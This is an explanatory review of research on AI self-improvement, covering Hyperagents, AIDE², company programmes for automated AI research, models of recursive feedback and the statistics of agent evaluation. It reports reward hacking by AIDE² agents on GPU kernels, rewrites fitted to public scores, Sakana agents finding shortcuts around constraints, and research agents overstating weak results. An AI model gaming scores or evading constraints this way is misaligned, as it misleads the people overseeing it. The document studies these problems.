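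Wang and colleagues also ran a longer search on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified and tested the resulting agent on SWE-bench Lite. The agent solved 40.1% of the Lite tasks that the search had not used, up from 34.8% for its ancestor. SWE-agent, a leading hand-built agent, solved 39.6% with the same model, one task fewer. Their claim of "human-level" agent design comes from a test with the larger model GPT-5, in which HGM's agent solved 57.3% of all 300 Lite tasks, including 93 that are also in SWE-bench Verified. The best checked entry on the leaderboard, SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet, had solved 56.7%.

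The Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) paper also proves that knowing the true clade-metaproductivity of every agent is enough to reproduce the decisions of Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. The proof assumes that only the final agent matters, that tests are repeatable, that proofs use no resources and that every self-modification uses the same amount. It doesn't show how close HGM's estimate is to the true value.

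A clade (an agent and its descendants) can score highly because the ancestor edits skilfully, or because the descendants inherited good code and changed little of it. Pooling the descendants' results can't separate these two explanations. This doesn't matter for finding good agents, but it matters a great deal for deciding whether an agent has become better at making improvements.

### Hyperagents: the task-solver and the modifier in one program

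In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue that the DGM is limited by its fixed procedure for diagnosing failures. They also argue that the DGM's premise fails outside coding, since an agent that learned to write better poetry would be no better at editing its own code. Jenny Zhang is the first author of both papers. Adding a second system to improve the fixed procedure would only raise the question of what improves the second system.

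A *hyperagent* is one program containing a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which can rewrite any of the program's code, including its own. In the first hyperagent, the task agent is a single call to a language model. The meta agent has a command shell and a file editor, and is given only the locations of the code and past results and the number of rounds left. An archive keeps earlier versions available as parents, as in the DGM. The main experiments keep the rules for choosing parents and evaluating agents fixed, so the meta agent cannot change those parts of the improvement procedure.

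On Polyglot, the hyperagents' median score over five runs rose from 14.0% to 34.0% on the 50 tasks that guided the search, and from 8.4% to 26.7% on the full benchmark. The DGM, whose designers wrote its instructions for coding, finished four points higher on both sets of tasks.

The other two tests were further from coding. In paper review, an agent reads a machine-learning paper and predicts whether a conference accepted it. In robot reward design, it writes a reward function that is used to teach a simulated four-legged robot a movement. The agents practised writing reward functions for walking forward, and the held-out task was to write one for raising the robot's torso as high as possible, which requires jumping. Each method worked on both problems together for 100 rounds. The table gives median held-out scores over five runs, with 95% confidence intervals.

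| Method | Paper review | Robot reward design |
|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| Fixed modifier | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| No archive | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |
| Original DGM | 0.0 (0.0–0.510) | 0.0 (0.0–0.090) |
| DGM adapted by hand | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |
| Existing hand-made solution | 0.630 | 0.348 |

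Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say that the initial agent scored zero on paper review because it didn't give its answers in the required format. The rise from 0 to 0.710 therefore comes partly from learning the format. Random guessing would get about half of these yes-or-no decisions right, so the gain in judgment is better measured from 0.5. The fixed modifier's median of zero almost certainly means that in most runs it never got the format right either.

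The robot results allow a cleaner comparison, because the initial agent sometimes produced a working reward function. The hyperagents scored 0.372 there, against 0.213 with the fixed modifier, and the intervals don't overlap, which is good evidence that letting the modifier change helped. The evidence that hyperagents outperform the DGM that people had adapted to each problem is weaker. Their medians were higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. Matching that DGM without the manual work is still useful.

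### Moving a learned modifier to a new domain

A run can produce better agents even if the meta agent has not become better at improving them, as the HGM example showed. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues tested the ability to improve agents separately by transferring hyperagents from earlier runs to a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. They chose one hyperagent from each run based on how much its descendants had improved on it, giving less weight to gains many generations later.

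They then held the meta agent fixed, gave it 50 rounds to produce new task agents, and measured how much the best one outperformed the starting task agent on held-out problems. They call this improvement@50. Swapping each half of the program separately gave four combinations.

| | Initial task agent | Transferred task agent |
|---|---|---|
| Initial meta agent | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.100 (0.0–0.560) |
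| Transferred meta agent | 0.620 (0.550–0.660) | 0.630 (0.540–0.630) |

Nearly all of the benefit came from the meta agent. The old and new meta agents started from the same task agent and had the same number of rounds, so inherited task-solving code can't explain the difference between 0.0 and 0.620. Agents from the hand-adapted DGM gained nothing when Zhang, Zhao and colleagues moved them to the new problem in the same way.

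The logs show some of what the meta agent had learned, including habits that are useful for any task. It had written itself a tool for tracking scores across generations and a memory for its conclusions. In one entry, it noted that generation 55 was the most accurate reviewer but too harsh, that generation 64 was better balanced, and that the next version should combine them.

The size of the gain is harder to interpret. The initial task agent again scored zero because of its output format, and the initial meta agent usually failed to fix the format in 50 rounds, so some of the 0.620 must come from fixing it. A longer experiment supports this reading. When the initial hyperagent could edit its own meta agent and had 200 rounds, it reached 0.610 on mathematics grading. Transferred hyperagents reached 0.640 under the same conditions, but the difference was not significant. The earlier experience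 helped at the start of the search, but may not have improved the final result.

In another run, a transferred meta agent started with ProofAutoGrader, a good hand-built grader, as its task agent. It raised the grader's accuracy on the full benchmark from 56.1% to 60.1%. Format was not a problem in this run, so the four-point gain may be a more realistic estimate of what the transferred meta agent adds to a competent agent, though there was no run with the initial meta agent for comparison. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say that their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

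### AIDE²: two loops and a private grade

The gap between doing tasks and improving agents should be smallest for an agent whose usual task is improvement. An AI research agent takes some code and a way of scoring it, and edits the code to raise the score. If the code belongs to a research agent and the score measures research ability, the agent can do the job with the skills it already has. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues at Weco AI, a company that develops research agents, built AIDE² on this idea and describe it in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026).

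AIDE² consists of two nested loops. In the inner loop, a research agent $a$ receives a task $t$, for instance a script that trains an image classifier. It edits the script again and again, and sees a public score for each version. When it has spent a fixed sum of money, it hands in one version, and the system gives that version a score $s_t$ on private data. The agent's grade is its average private score over all $T$ tasks:

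$$g(a) = \frac{s_1 + s_2 + \cdots + s_T}{T}$$

In the outer loop, a second agent reads the code and grades of the research agents produced so far and rewrites the best one. The rewritten agent then attempts every task several times and replaces the incumbent only if it earns a higher grade. The tasks cover machine-learning engineering, programming problems that call for clever heuristics, and harness design.

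The loop started from AIDE₀, a pared-down version of Weco's earlier agent AIDE. The outer-loop agent was AIDE-human, Weco's production agent, which the company's engineers had developed over two years. AIDE-human was also the baseline.

Each part of this design rules out a trivial explanation for a higher grade. The private scores stop a research agent from winning by fitting its work to the scores it can see. About a quarter of the graded rewrites that the loop rejected had beaten the incumbent on public scores, so this happened often enough to matter. The spending limit covers both the model's tokens and the cost of running the code, so an agent can't win by using more computation. Srikanth and colleagues used the same model, Gemini 3 Flash, in every inner-loop agent, so a better model can't explain the gains. The baseline guards against a problem that affected the DGM and SICA, where a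 crude first agent made large gains easy. The outer loop can still fit its rewrites to the selection tasks, because it sees their grades and chooses by them, and only tests on other tasks can rule that out.

### What the run found

Over eight days, the outer loop proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven, the last at step 85. The incumbent's grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the 0.749 that AIDE-human scored on the same tasks. Two other complete runs accepted two and four rewrites, so repeated improvement was not limited to one run, but the run that Srikanth and colleagues analyse in detail was the most productive of the three. Its seven accepted rewrites raised the grade by an average of only about 0.011 each. Srikanth and colleagues treat differences of 0.004 to 0.007 as small compared with the variation between runs, so one or more of the seven may have been accepted by chance.

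The rewrites addressed practical problems in AIDE₀, which always worked on its highest-scoring solution and put the whole search history into its prompts. The final agent, AIDE₈₅, divides its effort among five drafting strategies according to how well each has done, and regularly tries a different strategy on the best solution so far. It works from a short summary of recent attempts, which made its prompts up to about 50 times smaller than AIDE₀'s by the end of a run, so the same money buys more attempts.

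Another rule, meant to stop the agent from choosing a solution with a lucky score, had no effect on which solutions it chose when Srikanth and colleagues replayed it on the outside benchmarks. The new agent also included a patch that stopped one task's private scoring script from crashing whenever a single test case failed. The researchers point out that the system repaired this fault when it might have exploited it. But the patch also means that the rewrites could affect the evaluator, and it may have raised the grade without making the agent better at research.

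Srikanth and colleagues describe the process as recursive because each accepted rewrite becomes the agent that the next round edits. By the definition used here, the main run was not recursive. AIDE-human made all 99 proposals and never changed, so the improvement procedure was fixed. AIDE-human was also the product of two years of human engineering, which complicates the comparison between those two years and the eight days of automated work it did.

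### Four outside benchmarks

To see whether the gains extended beyond the selection tasks, Srikanth and colleagues tested the first agent, AIDE₄₇ (the incumbent after 47 steps) and the final agent on four benchmarks not used in the run. ALE-Bench consists of programming contests and MLE-Bench of data-science competitions, while FML-Bench uses machine-learning research code. In the fourth, based on WeatherBench 2, the agent has to improve the core of a physics-based weather model, which is unlike any of the selection tasks. The table gives means and standard errors.

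| Agent | ALE-Bench | MLE-Bench | FML-Bench (%) | WeatherBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE₀ | 1536 ± 33 | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 0.262 ± 0.205 |
| AIDE₄₇ | 1713 ± 26 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 19.7 ± 1.2 | 0.798 ± 0.003 |
| AIDE₈₅ | 1790 ± 9 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 0.793 ± 0.005 |
| AIDE-human | 1511 ± 35 | 0.708 ± 0.007 | 19.6 ± 1.0 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

Both discovered agents clearly improved on AIDE₀ in every evaluation, so the outer loop had not merely fitted its rewrites to the selection tasks. The gain on FML-Bench also cannot be explained by shorter prompts allowing more attempts, because that benchmark limits the number of steps instead of the cost. Shorter prompts did still help there, though, by preventing crashes like those that ended five of AIDE₀'s runs early.

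AIDE₈₅'s lead over AIDE-human is less consistent. The two agents are level on FML-Bench, and AIDE₈₅ leads by about one standard error on MLE-Bench. Its two large leads are on ALE-Bench and the weather task, where AIDE-human did poorly. On ALE-Bench, AIDE-human scored no better than the pared-down agent, and on the weather task, a single problem run three times, its results varied widely. The two discovered agents found the same kind of change to the weather model in every run, while AIDE₀ and AIDE-human each found it in at most one.

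Weco built the baseline, ran the comparison and has a commercial interest in both agents looking good. Its evidence that AIDE-human is a strong baseline comes from FML-Bench, where AIDE-human outscored six agents that the benchmark's creators had evaluated, but by margins that were small compared with the variation between runs. The discovered agents did no better than AIDE-human on that benchmark. A comparison with another organisation's best agent on ALE-Bench would be better evidence of how far the loop has gone beyond human design.

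Srikanth and colleagues also measured reward hacking, in which an agent raises its score without achieving what the score stands for. The agents sped up small programs for graphics processors and saw how fast each ran in isolation. Srikanth and colleagues then put these programs into real training code, and counted a case as reward hacking if a program that had seemed faster in isolation crashed or lost more than half of its speed-up. The rate was 55% for AIDE₀, 39% for AIDE₄₇ and 32% for AIDE₈₅, against 39% for AIDE-human. AIDE₈₅, the final agent, hacked the reward in three fewer of the 38 cases than AIDE-human.

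No one had selected the agents for this behaviour, and kernel programming was not among the selection tasks. One plausible cause is a line the outer loop added to the agent's prompts, reminding the model that a private test will decide its score and that it should prefer robust solutions. Srikanth and colleagues did not establish which rewrite was responsible. Their measure would also count a fragile but honest program as gaming, so the decline may reflect more careful engineering as much as less gaming.

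### Letting a discovered agent take over the outer loop

All these results concern the agents' performance at research tasks. For improvement to compound, a discovered agent would also have to be a better outer-loop agent than the one that discovered it. Srikanth and colleagues tested this in an experiment they call the *ignition test*. They ran the outer loop six times for 50 steps each, always with AIDE₄₇ as the agent to be improved. AIDE₄₇ itself proposed the rewrites in three runs, and AIDE-human proposed them in the other three.

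AIDE₄₇ kept finding improvements that the loop accepted. Its runs ended at an average grade of 0.780, compared with 0.782 for AIDE-human. AIDE₄₇ got close to its final level after about 20 steps and AIDE-human after about 40, which could mean that AIDE₄₇ learns faster from each attempt. But individual runs differed so much that Srikanth and colleagues consider the test inconclusive about which agent is the better improver, and say only that AIDE₄₇ was not obviously worse. They add that a firm answer would need more runs and outside benchmarks for each run's final agent, which would be prohibitively expensive.

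The setup may also have made a difference hard to see. Both averages are close to the main run's final score of 0.778, which suggests that the selection tasks leave little room above that level, at least for this model and budget. If so, a better improver could reach that level sooner but not finish higher. The test also didn't include AIDE₀ in the outer loop, which would show whether the accepted rewrites had made the agent a better improver than its ancestor. That is an easier standard than beating the product of two years of engineering.

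The ignition test and the transfer experiment with hyperagents test much the same thing, and the result for the hyperagents was clearly positive. However, their learned meta agent was compared with one that usually couldn't get a task agent to answer in the right format, while AIDE₄₇ was compared with a commercial product. So far, experiments have shown a system improving its own improvement procedure only where the original procedure was very weak.

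## Company programmes for AI that carries out AI research

AIDE² and the hyperagents improved a harness around a fixed model. Several companies want to automate a much larger loop, in which AI agents do the research that goes into the next model, from its training code to the experiments used to choose between designs. People still direct this work. Outsiders can't rerun the loop, or take the AI out of it to see what changes, so most of the evidence comes from figures the companies publish about themselves.

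### What three companies are aiming for

In June 2026, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the RSI Lab, a laboratory for recursive self-improvement, and a plan in four phases. The company will first build models designed for agents instead of chat. Those models will then do research from start to finish, like the company's AI Scientist, which generates ideas, runs experiments and writes papers. In the third phase, which Sakana calls recursive self-improvement, agents will write, benchmark and verify the code of the models they run on. The last phase would bring the technology to countries and institutions that can't afford the largest computing clusters.

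Sakana argues that self-improvement doesn't need computing on that scale, citing ShinkaEvolve, its program-search system, which solved optimisation problems with only 150 samples. This is weak support for the third phase, because scoring a candidate program for such a problem takes little computing, whereas testing a new model design means training a model. Sakana gives no dates for the four phases. It acknowledges failures in its systems so far, including self-modifications that passed benchmarks but failed in deployment, and agents that found shortcuts around their constraints.

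OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted in October 2025 that the company would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a more capable AI researcher by March 2028, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*. OpenAI declared the first goal reached "according to our measurements" in *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026. It defines an automated research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition includes no success rate, so it's hard to say what result would have counted as missing the deadline. The automated researcher planned for 2028 would also work under human supervision.

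Anthropic says more about what recursive self-improvement would involve than about when it might happen. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), the company says that it has not reached recursive self-improvement, which it defines strictly as having no people involved, and that the outcome is not inevitable. On the five-level standard from the first section, Anthropic's and OpenAI's work is mostly at L2, because people still judge the results and decide what goes into the next model.

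### What the published figures count

Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The company's software counts the merged production lines it can attribute to Claude. Anthropic considers the result conservative because the software misses some of Claude's lines, and the lines not attributed to Claude include files that other programs generated. A line count doesn't distinguish a routine test from a change to the training algorithm, or show who decided that the code was needed or how long engineers spent reviewing it. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

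A measure from September 2026 covers research as well as code. It uses a scale from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group that divided AI research into more than sixty tasks and rated each from 0 to 5 by how far current systems automate it. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes how Anthropic applied the scale. At level 3, AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At level 4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At level 5, no person takes part. Anthropic reviewed Slack messages and other internal records and placed 26% of its AI research and development at level 4 in August, up from less than 1% in February.

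It also placed more than 90% at level 3 or above. That includes the 26%, so roughly two thirds of the work is collaboration under close direction. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* adds that Anthropic found Claude operating fully autonomously in none of the measured work.

The share can rise without people handing over work they used to do. Anthropic describes employees using Claude for jobs that nobody would otherwise have done, such as long-deferred cleanup. If staff complete their usual 74 tasks in a month and Claude leads 26 extra chores of similar size, Claude's share is 26%, even though the staff are as busy as before and the next model may be no closer. An index built from written records could also miss work that leaves few of them, such as thinking about which experiment to run.

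OpenAI reports that in mid-August 2026, its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays, of eight hours each, for every workday of human labour. eWeek points out that this figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. For example, ten agents that each spend eight hours on the same bad idea add ten agent-workdays. Researchers also ran more experiments each, but OpenAI notes that its supply of computing had grown substantially too.

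The company's figures on success are more informative. An AI classifier examined researchers' sessions from January to July and sorted the tasks by how long a person would have needed to do them. Success rates generally rose, but a person had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. This figure excludes failed tasks. If six in ten tasks of that length succeeded, for instance, fewer than three in ten would have succeeded without help. OpenAI also excluded sessions whose outcome was unclear, and an "intervention" could presumably be anything from a reminder to substantial help.

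These tasks take a person at most one working day, while the definition of the research intern includes tasks that take a few days. The two are compatible, since an intern works under direction. However, an agent that needs help with half of its successful one-day tasks still takes up a good deal of a researcher's time. OpenAI also says that very little of what its agents write is high-level planning.

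### Why a share of code is not a speed-up

Suppose coding takes up 30% of the work of developing a model, and AI makes it four times faster. If the rest takes as long as before, the whole job takes $0.7 + 0.3/4 = 0.775$ of the original time, so the work goes about 1.3 times faster. In general, if a share $p$ of the work becomes $k$ times faster, the overall speed-up is

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/k}$$

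Even if coding took no time, the speed-up would be only $1/0.7$, about 1.4. A fourfold gain would have to apply to two thirds of the work to double the overall pace.

Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Anthropic says it has already run into it, with human review becoming a bottleneck as Claude wrote more code. The formula doesn't include the 80% figure. Even if Claude wrote every line, the speed-up would still depend on how much of the work is coding and how much faster that part becomes once review time is counted.

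In March 2026 Anthropic also polled 130 people from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without AI, though the company expects that the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) criticised a similar survey in Anthropic's risk report of February 2026. It concluded that the results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk because of the small sample and the framing of the questions, among other problems. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* limits the criticism to claims about Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models, so it doesn't directly concern the March poll, but both surveys share the difficulty of getting people to estimate their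 own speed-up.

Anthropic estimates that AI has sped up its research as a whole by much less than fourfold. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said in its August 2026 risk report that AI assistance had made its internal research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. This estimate is also the company's own judgment, but it covers the overall speed of research, which is what matters for a feedback loop, and Anthropic has no obvious commercial reason to understate it.

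### Two unpublished papers

AI agents do best at research when someone else has set the goal and the scoring method. In one Anthropic project, agents studied how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the performance gap they closed between the weak supervisor and the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% in roughly a week. The agents closed 97%, using a combined 800 hours of agent time and about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring method. The result did not transfer cleanly to production-size models.

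In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested an agent on research tasks that had no score. They obtained the research questions of two papers submitted to the NeurIPS conference, one about personas and one about TabPFN, a model for tabular data. Neither paper was public yet, so the agent could not look up the answers. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and further credits for experiments to write a paper good enough for a leading conference. The original authors then reviewed the agent's paper.

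The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents started well, proposing directions close to the ones the authors had taken. They then tested these ideas on small, hand-picked or synthetic datasets and presented the negative results as substantive findings, although such data could not support them.

The agents also had warning that something was wrong. They sent their drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times, and their own reviewer never recommended acceptance. Many of its objections matched those that the human reviewers made later. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats. Both gave up their most ambitious targets within ten hours and never fundamentally changed their approach, although they finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

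Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers weren't neutral. They knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had spent months on a different approach to the same question. No one gave a human team the same six days, so it's unclear how many good researchers would have passed. But the unspent money suggests that a larger budget alone would not have saved these papers. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness, Codex, went wrong in nearly all the same ways, so a fault in the first harness is a less likely explanation.

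The usual alternative is to submit AI-written papers for blind review, but acceptance depends partly on chance. Sakana's AI Scientist-v2 got one of three manuscripts past the acceptance threshold of an ICLR workshop in 2025. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same submissions, the results implied that a rerun would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A company that submits enough papers can therefore expect some to be accepted by luck.

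Even so, models' research judgment may be improving. Anthropic took 129 moments at which one of its researchers had gone down an unproductive path and asked various models what they would do next. A Claude model acting as judge, which could see how the session turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice in 64% of cases, compared with 51% for a model from the previous November. But at 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. A researcher who let the model decide would avoid some detours but lose many good decisions, unless they could tell in advance when their own choice would be a mistake.

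### An estimate of the feedback

If AI speeds up research, and research produces better AI, progress might keep accelerating even without more staff or chips. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call this self-sustaining acceleration and work out when it happens. They follow a gain around the loop. Better algorithms make models more capable, capable models add to the research effort, and research effort produces better algorithms. The acceleration sustains itself if

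$$\rho \times \varepsilon_{R,C} \times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

Here $\varepsilon_{C,A}$ measures how strongly capability responds to more efficient algorithms, $\varepsilon_{R,C}$ measures how strongly research effort responds to capability, and $\rho$ measures how much algorithms improve for a given increase in research effort. Each is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another.

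Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They treat one point on the index as one logarithmic unit of capability, which gives $\varepsilon_{C,A} \approx 6.5$. They set $\rho$ to about 1 because algorithmic efficiency and the inputs to research have both roughly tripled each year. The condition then requires $\varepsilon_{R,C} > 1/6.5$, or about 0.15, so a model one point higher must add about 15% to research productivity. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7.

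There is hardly any direct evidence on that last quantity, so Cunningham and colleagues estimate it roughly. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI had no clear benefit for engineers' productivity. If researchers have since become four times as productive, as the Anthropic poll suggests, each point multiplies productivity by $4^{1/16}$, a gain of about 9%. The product of the three terms is then about 0.56. A 10% improvement in algorithms would lead to a further 5.5% through better AI, then 3%, and progressively less after that. They conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining.

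The estimate could be too high or too low. The fourfold gain is self-reported and concerns only people's output, but research also needs computing. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries account for a third of the cost of training models. If the same share applies to research and determines how much labour contributes, total research effort would have grown by a factor of only $4^{1/3}$, about 1.6. That growth comes to only 3% a point, and it would fit Anthropic's statement that its research isn't yet twice as fast.

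However, an average over 16 points hides any recent rise. If researchers' entire gain had come from the last nine points, the recent return would be almost 17% a point, just above the threshold. The calculation also combines the score of Opus 4.8 with a poll about a different model, Mythos Preview. Cunningham and colleagues think that the return has been increasing, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Their result is reasonable evidence that the average return since early 2025 was below the threshold, but much weaker evidence about what the next model will do.

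Bottlenecks could still limit the loop. More AI researchers may need more computing power for experiments, or easy improvements may run out. Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish narrow abilities, such as raising a benchmark score, from the broad abilities that matter elsewhere in the economy. The loop might accelerate first for narrow abilities. The contrast between the agents that closed 97% of a measured gap and those that wrote two rejected papers gives this idea some support.

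### Telling recursive progress from fast progress

A laboratory can make rapid progress because its AI is improving its AI, or because it has bought more chips and hired more people. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, offers a way to distinguish the two, published in the same month as the estimate above. He defines a reproduction number, much like the one for an infectious disease:

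$$\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{AI}} = \frac{\chi a}{\sigma}$$

The recursive gain $a$ is the amount by which a small improvement in AI's research ability would raise later research productivity if nothing got in the way. The fraction $\chi$, between 0 and 1, is the part of that gain that reaches the next system after review, testing and training. The hardening rate $\sigma$ is how quickly progress becomes more difficult as the field advances.

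If a lucky discovery puts a laboratory 10% ahead of where it would have been, its better AI speeds up the next round of research, but the laboratory also reaches harder problems sooner. When research is fast relative to the time needed to develop a successor, each development cycle multiplies the lead by about $\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{AI}}$. With a value of 0.5, the lead shrinks to 5% and then 2.5%, while with 1.2 it grows to 12% and then 14.4%. Burtsev uses "self-amplifying" only when the lead grows. If progress is measured by the logarithm of algorithmic efficiency, $\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{AI}}$ equals Cunningham and colleagues' product, so their rough estimate gives it a value of 0.56.

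The formula doesn't include how much research a laboratory does each year. In Burtsev's basic model, doubling staff and computing speeds up the feedback but also uses up the easier discoveries faster, so $\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{AI}}$ stays the same. A steep benchmark curve therefore doesn't prove recursion. Recursion can also produce a shallow curve, because the time needed to develop a successor limits how fast a lead can grow. With half-year cycles and a reproduction number of 1.2, a lead would take at least 1.9 years to double, which could easily be mistaken for ordinary progress.

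Feedback can speed up progress even when the reproduction number is below 1. In one of Burtsev's simulations, the number stays below 1 throughout, yet a distant capability level arrives in year 74 instead of year 96. A number above 1 may later fall if problems become hard enough. Laboratories can also amplify each other's work. If two laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.7 on their own, and each gains 0.4 from the other's advances, their combined number is 1.1.

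Burtsev's framework specifies what to measure, but he says that no direct empirical estimates constrain its recursive gain or hardening rate, and he chose the values in his simulations to illustrate different outcomes. A laboratory could start by giving similar research projects to teams with successive models, holding staff and computing fixed, and checking whether each new model adds more to research productivity than the last. The share of merged code can't substitute for this test, because it could rise whether the reproduction number is above or below 1.

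Cunningham and colleagues list figures that companies could feasibly publish, such as how much their algorithmic efficiency has grown and how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI. They also suggest asking managers how much more their teams would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both. In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) at the policy research institute RAND find no systematic reporting on the share of research that AI automates, the computing it directs or the improvements that come from its ideas. They wrote in October, after OpenAI and Anthropic published their September figures. Anthropic plans to update its index regularly, which should help, but each company still chooses what to count. In July 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train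 a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues found no mention of this in the model's 81-page system card, the document that describes its abilities and risks.

### Whether to pursue automated research, and at what pace

OpenAI argues that automated research would make advanced AI cheaper for everyone and could help with safety, because a system that can do AI research can also study how to keep AI under control. It admits that it doesn't yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that, on the same early-September weekend, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, set out the growing dangers and called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules.

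In a sample week in July 2026, Anthropic spent about 6% of its AI research computing on safety. For research driven by AI, the share was about 12%. Reuters reports that Anthropic considers these figures conservative because it counted work that helped safety and capability equally as capability work. By these figures, even a company known for its concern with safety devoted most of its automated research to making AI more capable.

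On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for government regulation and a broader industry slowdown. Ghaffary describes the reaction in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. President Trump dismissed fears about AI as "a hoax" and rejected new rules. Altman had also urged a slower pace, but he and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that AI companies would manage the pace safely on their own. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said that laboratories should rely on independent evaluators and advisers to make sure their models are safe. Much of the executives' disagreement was about who should control the pace.

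Anthropic had set out the main difficulty with a pause in June. A company that pauses alone mostly changes who is in the lead, and the least cautious developers could catch up. A wider pause would require leading laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped. This would be difficult because training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos. Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if others at the frontier verifiably did so. This is a real commitment only if somebody builds a way to verify a pause, and a company can carry on while it waits for one. If Sakana's plan succeeded, verification would be even harder, because a laboratory with modest computing power is easier to overlook than one with a giant cluster.

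In August, OpenAI restricted its Astra model to more secure research environments after early evidence that the model might have critical cyber capabilities. The computing allocated to Astra-class training and experiments fell by 59.2% in the following week, but the allocation to other models rose enough to offset about 85% of the decline. Restricting one model may therefore shift research to other models more than it slows research overall.

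Burtsev's model suggests that the effect of a slowdown also depends on its form. A limit on computing would slow research, but in the basic model it would leave the reproduction number unchanged, so a self-amplifying system would remain self-amplifying. Requiring people to review AI-generated research before it goes into a successor would lengthen each cycle. It would also lower the share of gains that reach the successor if reviewers rejected work or couldn't keep up. Anthropic says human review has already become a bottleneck for code, and companies are working to remove that bottleneck. Anthropic now has Claude review every proposed change to its codebase.

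## Telling a real gain from chance, selection and extra computing

Suppose the coding agent solves 20 of 40 test tasks. It drafts ten new versions of its harness, tests each on the same 40 tasks and keeps the best one, which solves 25. Its score has risen from 50% to 62.5%, a gain of the size that papers on self-improvement often report. But if all eleven versions were equally good, each with an independent 50% chance of solving any task, the best of the ten new ones would still solve 25 or more over half the time. And if the new version makes two attempts at each task where the old one made one, it may score higher only because it uses more computing.

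### How far a score moves when nothing changes

An agent given the same task twice rarely takes the same steps. Models generate text partly at random, and even with that randomness switched off, a model hosted by a company can answer the same request differently. A small early difference, such as which file the agent opens first, can determine whether it finds a bug.

If an agent has the same chance $p$ of solving each of $n$ tasks, the standard error of its score, which is the typical distance between one run's score and the long-run average, is

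$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{40}} \approx 0.079$$

or about 8 points. About a third of runs would miss the average by more than that. A comparison between two runs contains the noise of both, which raises the standard error to about 11 points. By this measure, some of the differences in earlier sections are small. The Huxley-Gödel Machine beat the DGM by two tasks out of 60, but the standard error of a single score on 60 tasks can be almost four tasks.

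The coin-toss assumption is a worst case. An agent that always solves half of its tasks and never solves the rest would score exactly 50% every time. Researchers therefore have to measure the noise, which they can do by running the unchanged agent again under the same conditions as a frozen control. The control also picks up changes in the surroundings. If the provider updates the model halfway through the experiment, the frozen agent's score should shift too.

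Researchers have to repeat the whole self-improvement process to see how much its results vary, because rerunning a finished agent doesn't show this. *SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that write control programs for robots and keep useful code and notes in a library. Two runs with the same model and method ended 20.9 points apart. In another case, three runs of Claude Opus 5 scored 4.6%, 15.5% and 23.6%. In the worst run, the agent wrote a faulty check for whether it had put an object in the right place, and every later session inherited it. An accident early in a run can therefore cause a lasting difference between agents.

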